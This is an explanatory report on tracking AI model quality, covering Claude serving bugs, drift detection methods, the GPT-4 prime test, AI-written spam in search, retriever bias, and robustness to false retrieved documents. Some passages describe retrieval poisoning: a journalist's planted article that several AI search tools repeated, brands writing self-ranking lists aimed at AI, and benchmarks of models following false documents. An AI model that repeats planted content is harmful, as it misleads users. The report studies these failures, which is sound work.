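In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, especially at writing code. On 17 September Anthropic published a postmortem that blamed three bugs in its serving infrastructure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the main details:

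- **Routing.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers because of an error in handling the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors while the model was generating tokens (words or pieces of words). It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
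- **Token selection.** At each step a model gives every possible token a probability, and the software often chooses only among the most probable few. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find those few. A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, made that method go wrong. Requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 suffered for almost two weeks.

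According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the second bug produced odd characters and broken code, and the third made models tend to pick poorer continuations. Because the bugs overlapped, users' reports were hard to interpret. In the last week of August, a Sonnet user could encounter the first two bugs, an Opus user only the second, and a Haiku user only the third. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) dates the routing problem from 5 August to 4 September, with its impact growing from 29 August. Sonnet was therefore getting worse just as Opus recovered, and people comparing their experiences online could not have agreed on a model, a date or a symptom.

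Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems for weeks, probably in part because most requests were unaffected. If misrouting lowered accuracy by 10 points (an invented figure), a user whose requests went to the wrong server would have seen the full drop, but the average would have fallen only 1.6 points even in the worst hour. A fall that small would not stand out, because the difference between two runs of a 1,000-question test at about 80% accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points.

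Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the mistakes did not show in the final scores. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at most conversations unless a user had submitted them as feedback. Anthropic said in its incident notice that detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs.

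### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends a user's requests to a Claude model together with instructions and the session history. Complaints about it built up from March 2026. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, was unaffected.

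The earliest change was deliberate: on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the change. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

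On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code with a change meant to reduce costs. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session history, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn from then on, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because it occurred only in old sessions and two unrelated experiments masked it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When engineers later had two Claude models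 review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so from 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more, and at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file). Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (an ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

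A 3% drop on one test out of many could be luck, though that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic adds that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. This is the kind of interaction shown in the two-by-two table, here between two lines of text. A test of the new line with an older prompt could easily have missed it.

### Detecting a change from outside

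Customers can't run ablations on a company's service, but they can check whether it still responds as it did last week. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a prompt consisting of the letter "x". They ask for a single token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave them. These values wobble from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two sets of requests:

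$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two sets. The researchers test whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce by pooling all the results, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a split gives a value at least as large.

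The method was tested on 290 altered copies of five small models, some of which had received only one extra step of training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at telling altered from unaltered models, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

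Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a real change had happened, so they set a strict threshold: $S$ had to be above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

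Most services don't reveal these probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the words of the reply. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the raw scores of the two tokens differ by $d$, the model chooses the first with probability

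$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a small change to the model moves $d$ from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p$ goes from 50% to 51.2%, and an observer would need thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it goes from 50% to 99.3%, which a handful of replies would show. With no tie, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the leading token wins every time both before and after the change. The researchers prove the general result. As the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal relative to the noise grows without limit for almost any change if the prompt has a tie, and shrinks to nothing if it does not.

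They send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Later, they send five of these prompts three times each and test whether the mix of answers has shifted, which usually means that one of the two tied answers has disappeared. They found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, against $67 for the nearest competing method that also uses only the text of the answers. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, eight showed a lasting change. A public record confirms one of these changes, Together AI's switch to a different model.

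None of these alarms shows that quality fell. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a related test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* It repeatedly prompts a model to pick a letter, number or colour and compares the distribution of its answers with that of a trusted copy. They found that changing a setting or the system prompt can set off the alarm even though the model is the same. Fixing a bug would presumably set it off as readily as introducing one.

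Finding no change doesn't prove that the system is working properly either. Neither method would have caught the bug in Claude Code's session history, because the bug didn't affect the API and a one-letter request doesn't continue an hour-old session. These checks can help an operator decide when to run a proper test of the answers.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In 2023, many users mistook a change in GPT-4 for a decline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of the model that OpenAI had saved in March and June. The most widely shared result came from a test that asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

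All 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would get zero, though neither can do any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed this out and tried 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and their published breakdown gives these scores:

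| GPT-4 accuracy (%) | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 composites | 70.4 | 99.8 |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 |

A test with only primes shows a collapse, while a test with only composites would have shown a large improvement. The balanced test still shows a fall of 33 points from 84%, so the criticism doesn't eliminate the decline. But a simple rule that called numbers ending in 5 or an even digit composite, and all others prime, would also score about 84%. This is because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in those digits. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to block that shortcut, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse on their composites.

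The model clearly changed in how it responded to an instruction to think step by step. In March it wrote 638 characters on average, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it wrote about four characters, roughly the length of "[No]", and the instruction made no difference to its accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a change in behaviour, not capability. Behaviour is what a model does with a particular prompt, and capability is what it can do with the right prompt. Models get most of their capabilities from pre-training, the long first stage of training, which was too expensive to repeat for each update. Companies regularly adjust behaviour with fine-tuning, a much cheaper later stage. One would therefore expect behaviour to change while capability stays the same.

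The distinction between a model's capability and its behavior is sounder than the argument for it. A provider can put a newly pre-trained model behind an old name, and a serving bug like the one that affected Gemma 3 damages the model's computation. In either case, a different prompt may not restore the old performance. Trying other prompts is still useful, because if one restores the old score, the capability is still there. If none does, the capability may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right prompt.

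A change in how a model formats its answers can disrupt a user's work as much as a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the newer version put extra text around the code, and that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. Any product that ran the answers without removing that text would still have broken. But GPT-4 did not get worse on every test. Its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, while its score on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%.

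### How far to trust user complaints

In both Anthropic cases, users correctly reported a decline before the company's tests detected it, but much of their evidence was weak. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and argued that the model had been reasoning less deeply since February. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026), the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, replied that one change she cited only hid the reasoning. Two of the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed were active when she published, but both had begun in March, so they can't explain a decline that started in February.

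Ten days later, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for false statements, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof of a downgrade. The first run used six tasks and the second used 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, found that the score on the six shared tasks had dropped by only 2.2 points. By the announcement, Anthropic had already repaired two of the faults and had not yet introduced the third.

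A company's statements can be incomplete too. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (16 April 2026), Anthropic pointed to a March post about the effort setting, although it had fixed the session-history bug six days before the article appeared.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, in October 2025. The team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes several small problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. More sessions were running long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy fell with each summary. Users had also connected more outside tools, which makes the assistant's job harder even when nothing is wrong with the system.

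The most useful complaints described a specific symptom. Some Codex users reported answers that switched language mid-sentence, and engineers traced this to a bug in how the software selected tokens. The bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, far too few to noticeably change an average score.

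## Spam, AI-written pages and the search ranking that selects them

A bad web page can harm an assistant's answers only if a search engine ranks it high enough for the model to read. The number of bad pages on the web is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

### Writing pages to rank

Many review pages make money through affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader follows one to a shop and buys something. The commission is the same whether or not the owner tested the product, so the owner can earn more by working on the page's ranking than by working on the review. Search engine optimization (SEO) means shaping a page so that search engines rank it higher, for example by putting popular search terms in the headings or getting other sites to link to it. SEO isn't spam in itself, because it also helps people find good pages.

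AI has made this kind of publishing very cheap. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI-written text, describes 18 such sites that share one advertising account and together hold over 290,000 posts. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one fictitious author with an AI-made portrait. Other publishers take over old web addresses. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

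Some pages are aimed at AI systems rather than people. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-written "best X" lists in which they rank themselves first. Propagandists can use the same approach.

For an experiment published by Search Engine Land, the experimenters put 2,000 AI-written articles on 20 new websites and then left the sites alone. Google indexed about 71% of the pages within 36 days, and they appeared in search results over 122,000 times in the first month. Their rankings collapsed between the third and sixth months. The experiment had no human-written sites for comparison, so Google may have demoted the pages because they were new and unlinked rather than because AI wrote them. Either way, the pages could do much less harm in the sixth month than in the second, because people were less likely to see them.

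### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested the common complaint that spam was overwhelming search results. They prepared 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected results first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023.

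As a baseline, the researchers ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple public formula called BM25. BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. ChatNoir searched ClueWeb22, a snapshot of 200 million popular web pages.

| Pages with affiliate links | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Bing results | 42 |
| DuckDuckGo results | 41 |
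| Google results (through Startpage) | 29 |
| ChatNoir results | 18 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35 |

Spam need not explain the whole gap between 2.35% and 29%, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. Reviews made up 7% of ClueWeb22 and 39% of ChatNoir's results, so even a simple formula that doesn't particularly favor spam returned a far higher share of affiliate pages than the collection's average. The remaining 11 points between ChatNoir and Google could reflect SEO aimed at Google, Google finding more reviews (54% of its results), or differences between the live web and the snapshot.

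Pages nearer the top of the search results had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links at that position was almost perfect, at −0.99. But this figure comes from averages over huge numbers of pages, and the number of affiliate links on a single page hardly predicts its rank.

Spam sites often disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of a ranking update, but affiliate pages then gradually returned until the next one. Google had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70%. But on every engine, the pages' vocabulary became less varied.

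### What a comparison of engines can establish

Finding out whether a rise in spam comes from a search engine's ranking or from the web itself requires comparing several engines. If spam rises on only one, its ranking is the likely cause, because all the engines draw on roughly the same web. If spam rises on all of them, the web is the more likely cause.

The search engines are not independent. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so Bevendorff and colleagues in effect studied two commercial engines rather than three. Google is also the main target of SEO, and a spammer who loses Google's traffic may abandon a site, which then drops out of Bing as well. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam itself or had benefited from Google's updates.

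The ChatNoir baseline doesn't solve this problem, because its collection of pages stayed the same along with its formula. The two-by-two table still lacks a score for an old ranking on the new web. Running BM25 on a fresh crawl at each date would supply that score, with BM25 serving as a pivot system. The fall in vocabulary on every engine is the study's best evidence that the web itself changed, although varied wording is only a rough sign of quality.

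The data therefore don't establish that Google got worse overall. The study covers one year of one kind of search, chosen because it attracts spam, and it measures features of pages rather than whether people found good advice. Google got slightly better on affiliate spam. The result also depends on when the data were collected. The first collection came after one Google reviews update, and as Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* points out, the last came before another, in November 2023. Google has continued to intervene, and it finished its latest spam update in October 2026, according to *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026).

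### How much of the web AI now writes

Later measurements mostly count AI-written text instead of affiliate links. Several come from universities, including the largest, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages. Another comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit. Southern (2026) summarises its results in *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

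Companies with a stake in the answer produced the rest. One is the search-visibility firm Graphite, and several of the figures come from its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* and *AI Search Collapse*. Another, Originality.ai, sells the detector it uses in its running study, *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*. The September 2025 figure below comes from that study's Hindi edition.

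| Text | Date | AI-written (%) | Detector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles | Early 2026 | 50 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | Graphite |
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | Visokay and colleagues |
| English web pages | Reported August 2026 | 10 | One detector, uncorrected | Pew, in Southern |
| Websites consisting mostly of AI text | January to July 2026 | 20.9 | Binoculars | He and Govindan |
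| The same, among sites in Bing's how-to results | 2025 | 13.6 | Binoculars | He and Govindan |
| Articles in Google results | June 2025 | 14 | Surfer | Graphite |
| Top Google results | September 2025 | 17.3 | Originality.ai | Originality.ai |
| Sources cited by four AI search engines | Published 2026 | 16 | Pangram | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
| Articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity | 2025 | 18 | Surfer | Graphite |
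| Sources cited by ChatGPT, mostly for "best X" questions | June 2026 | 42.7 | GPTZero | Graphite |

These figures differ partly because they count different things. Graphite's 50% is a share of new articles and has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues measured everything on the crawlable web, old and new, and found that the AI-written share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. Both can be right, because if half of new articles are AI-written, they keep raising the share across a web that began with almost none. But for that growth to speed up, people would probably also have to be publishing more, or using AI for pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles. The figures also depend on the definition of "AI-written". In Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, pages written purely by AI were about 3% of search results,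 and pages that were more than half AI were 12%.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% from Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Some of it may arise because Visokay and colleagues also counted text that AI had only edited, and because they corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Pew's restriction to English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found an even higher share, 32.8%, among English-only pages.

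### Correcting for detector error

A detector misses some AI-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If $p$ is the true share of AI-written pages, the share that the detector flags is

$$\text{observed share} = p \times \text{true-positive rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags. Suppose that a detector flags 17% of search results, close to Originality.ai's figure, and that its rates are 95% and 5% (invented for the example). Solving for $p$ gives

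$$p=\frac{0.17-0.05}{0.95-0.05}\approx 0.13$$

The true share is therefore about 13%, and about 4 of every 17 flagged pages are human-written. With a false-positive rate of 1.8%, which Graphite measured for Pangram on articles published before ChatGPT, the true share would be 16%. False positives matter most when AI text is rare. In a hypothetical example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI-written, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flags.

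Missed pages, by contrast, make the figure too low. Allaham and Diakopoulos tried Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had described as AI-generated, and it missed about 31%. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among the cited sources and raised no false alarms, the true figure would be about 23% instead of 16%. But nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written, so the true miss rate may be lower.

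A single correction for false alarms won't suit every kind of page. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on .com sites. They estimated separate false-alarm rates by language, length and type of site, using pages collected before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. After this correction, their estimates of AI text for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well other sites link to a domain. Very little AI text existed then, so some error probably remains.

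Detectors also become outdated. He and Govindan's method worked well in mid-2025, but in September 2026 it recognised none of the 67 sites they made with a new version of the website builder Wix. It also detected none of the sites written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. As a detector misses more AI text, its results can show a decline when the true share is rising. If the true share rises from 20% to 25% while the true-positive rate falls from 95% to 70% and the false-positive rate stays at 2%, the detector flags 20.6% of pages at first and 19.0% later. He and Govindan suspect that something similar caused a dip in their figures for late 2025.

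### From the web to the results

Graphite concludes that AI-written articles do badly in search because they make up half of new articles but only 14% of those in Google's results. This comparison is biased against AI-written articles, since Google's results include many pages from before ChatGPT existed. The rankings are better evidence. AI-written articles held only 7% of the first places, and when Graphite compared one AI-written and one human-written page for the same search term, the human-written page tended to rank higher.

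Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* similarly found that pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in results two to three times as often as pages with a lot. Ahrefs sells SEO tools and used its own AI detector. Search Engine Journal notes that some pages with an AI score of 100% still reached the top three, and that a high score doesn't prove that Google acted against a page. Human-written pages may simply be older and have more links.

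Bing seems to distinguish much less between AI-written sites and others. In a study by He and Govindan, 43.8% of 10,000 how-to questions searched on Bing returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest.

The choice of search system can matter as much as the state of the web. When Allaham and Diakopoulos put the same questions to four AI search engines, AI-written pages made up 27.8% of Microsoft Copilot's cited sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. The engines searched roughly the same web, so most of the difference must come from how each one searched, ranked and cited pages, and from which sites let it access their pages.

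Graphite's much higher figure for ChatGPT comes mainly from questions that marketers often target, such as who the best streamers are, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment. Graphite also counted pages that the detector labelled as mixed.

Graphite measured ChatGPT's sources twice with the same questions, and the AI-written share rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June. It rose more within each type of question, from 41.1% to 45.8% for comparisons of products, places or people and from 20.6% to 27.5% for general advice. The overall rise was smaller because advice questions, which had a lower AI-written share, accounted for more of the sources in June. But OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's model or search between the two dates, so the increase doesn't prove that the web got worse.

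### Retrievers that learn to prefer AI text

A ranking can also favour AI text without anyone intending it. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tend to rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. A neural retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks each passage by how closely its list matches the question's. One proposed explanation was that these retrievers are built much like the models that write the text.

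Two experiments from 2026 trace the preference to training instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the 2024 result with four retrievers, but all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages labelled as relevant. They therefore compared the retriever Contriever before and after that training. The test used 7,830 questions and a collection containing each human-written passage and an AI rewrite of it.

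| Correct passage ranked first (%) | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Before MS MARCO training | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| After MS MARCO training | 25.9 | 32.5 |

The training improved Contriever's retrieval. It ranked either the human or the AI version first for 58.4% of questions, up from 43.1%, but nearly all of the gain went to the AI versions. Other retrievers without this training showed no consistent preference. One favoured AI text on scientific claims and human text on general questions.

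*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured AI text on every dataset, though chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The researchers attribute this to style. Passages labelled as relevant also differ in style from the rest of the collection, for instance by being more fluent and predictable, and AI text differs from human text in the same way. A retriever can therefore learn to treat style as a sign of relevance.

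To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the passages that the retriever learned to reject. On their scale, −1 means only AI passages reach the top five and 1 means only human ones do. The average score was −0.109 when the rejected passages came from the wider collection, and −0.023 when they were passages labelled as relevant to other questions, so that their style matched. The second method also produced a less accurate retriever. A different fix leaves the training alone and removes the part of each passage's numbers that separates AI text from human text. It cut the bias to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever.

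It is still unclear which features of style matter. Predictability alone explains very little. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033, and a separate test by Xion and Nejdl found almost no link. Huang and colleagues say the training labels plausibly contribute to the bias but are not its only cause. The retrievers were also small research systems, whereas Google's results seem to lean towards human text.

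Nevertheless, the experiments show that a system's own ranking can produce part of what looks like pollution. Suppose that 20% of the pages relevant to a question are AI-written. A neutral retriever returns 20% AI-written pages. One that is twice as likely to pick an AI-written page as a human one returns

$$\frac{2\times 0.2}{2\times 0.2+0.8}\approx 33\%$$

An auditor who counted AI-written pages only in the search results would report a sharp rise in pollution after a switch from the first retriever to the second, even though nobody had published a new page. Also counting them in the whole collection would show that only the ranking had changed. If the AI-written pages are accurate, as the rewrites in these experiments were meant to be, the answers need not get worse.

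The generator selects again when it chooses which documents to cite. In a simulation by Graphite, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own earlier answers, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written sources and 7.4% of human-written ones. A large gap remained among sources that the same family of models rated equally relevant, direct and well organised.

### When good sources block AI crawlers

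The pages an assistant reads can also get worse without new spam or a change in ranking. AI companies collect pages with crawlers, programs that visit websites automatically, and site owners can ask them to stay away in a file called robots.txt. According to *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026), many publishers now do this because AI tools use their work but send them few readers. Sites that spread misinformation are far less likely to make this request.

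Suppose 60 good pages and 40 poor ones answer a question. If 20 of the good pages block the crawler, the poor share rises from 40% to 50%. An audit that reported only the percentage would suggest that the number of poor pages had grown, while a count would show the same 40 as before.

Cloudflare, which serves at least 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites, planned to block AI crawlers by default from 15 September 2026 on pages that carry advertising. McKay and Spina expected this to remove up to 30% of top sites from Google's AI summaries. That figure is an upper limit, since many pages carry no advertising and site owners can change the default.

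Publishers that block AI crawlers can't always keep their articles out of the answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that several chatbots seemed to ignore publishers' instructions, and that AI search tools cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A reader may then see a correct fact credited to an unfamiliar site.

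A page that is blocked to an AI system still opens normally in a person's browser, so someone who checks the answer by hand will find the official source and may wrongly conclude that the model overlooked it. The operator can tell whether the page was blocked if its software records refused requests.

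## What polluted documents do to a model's answers

A polluted page can reach the model without affecting the answer. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that falsely named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude did not treat it as true. The systems all drew on roughly the same web, so the difference came from what each one retrieved or how much weight its model gave the page.

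### Weighing documents against weights

When a false document contradicts what a model learned in training, it does harm only if the model follows it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often that happens. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, altered the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts, and gave the document to six models. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it 90% of the time, so Opus was not simply ignoring documents.

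The models were more likely to adopt a false claim if they had little confidence in their own answer or if the claim was close to the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, 45 mg with a document that gave 45 mg, and 20 mg with one that gave 300 mg. Models are therefore most likely to repeat modest errors, which human readers are also less likely to notice. Newer models probably resist false claims better, but they still need some knowledge of the subject to do so. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports that, in tests with conflicting evidence in two languages, accuracy was lowest where a model had no reliable knowledge in either.

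Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, worked out what a system would need to know to settle such a conflict correctly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right and the model wrong are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{document right}\mid E)}{P(\text{model right}\mid E)}=\log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m}+\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{document right})}{P(E\mid\text{model right})}$$

Here $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are how often the document and the model's own answer are right when the two disagree, and $E$ is everything the system can observe about this case. Suppose that in disagreements the document is right 80% of the time and the model 10%. Before the system looks at the document, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the document over the model's answer. If the document looks like a content farm page, and such pages are 20 times as common when the model is right as when the document is right, the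 odds fall to 0.4 to 1 and the system should trust the model's own answer.

The first term depends on the state of the web, which no single question reveals. Existing methods instead build in a fixed tendency to trust one source or the other. Pham Van and Tran show that the score of any fixed rule then changes in a straight line with the share of documents that are right, $\pi$:

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

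A Qwen model answered the same questions with correct documents and with false ones. Its score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were false. With 70 and −60 as typical scores, reducing the share of correct documents from 90% to 60% lowers the score from 57 to 18, although the model hasn't changed. Without documents, the model scored about −1. Following the documents is therefore better than answering without them only when more than about 45% of them are correct, so a habit that suits today's web could become a serious fault if the web gets worse.

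AdaCAD, an existing method, increases a document's influence in proportion to how much the document changes the model's predictions. This goes wrong because the size of the change doesn't indicate whether the document is right. With correct documents, AdaCAD raised a Llama model's score from 55.7 to 66.8, the best result of any method. Pham Van and Tran also examined 267 cases in which the document was false and the model could answer correctly without it. The ordinary model gave wrong answers in 19.9% of these cases and AdaCAD in 69.7%, a failure that tests using only correct documents would have missed.

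### Clean documents hide the differences between models

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested this more systematically, with five systems and 15 conditions. They started from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each question into a short reference article that states the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then wrote 12 damaged versions of every article. There were four kinds of damage, each in a subtle, a moderate and an obvious form:

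- **False answer.** The article presents a wrong option as the correct one.
- **Contradiction.** The article keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- **Numeric typo.** A figure in the right answer has a missing, extra or swapped digit.
- **Off-topic text.** The article ends with a few irrelevant sentences.

All 182,546 articles went into one collection, from which the same retriever fetched five passages for each of 700 questions. A filter controlled which versions the retriever could search. In the other three conditions, the models had no documents, only clean documents, or the whole mixed collection. The table gives averages over the three severities.

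| Accuracy (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typos | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradictions | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| False answers | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
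| Everything mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

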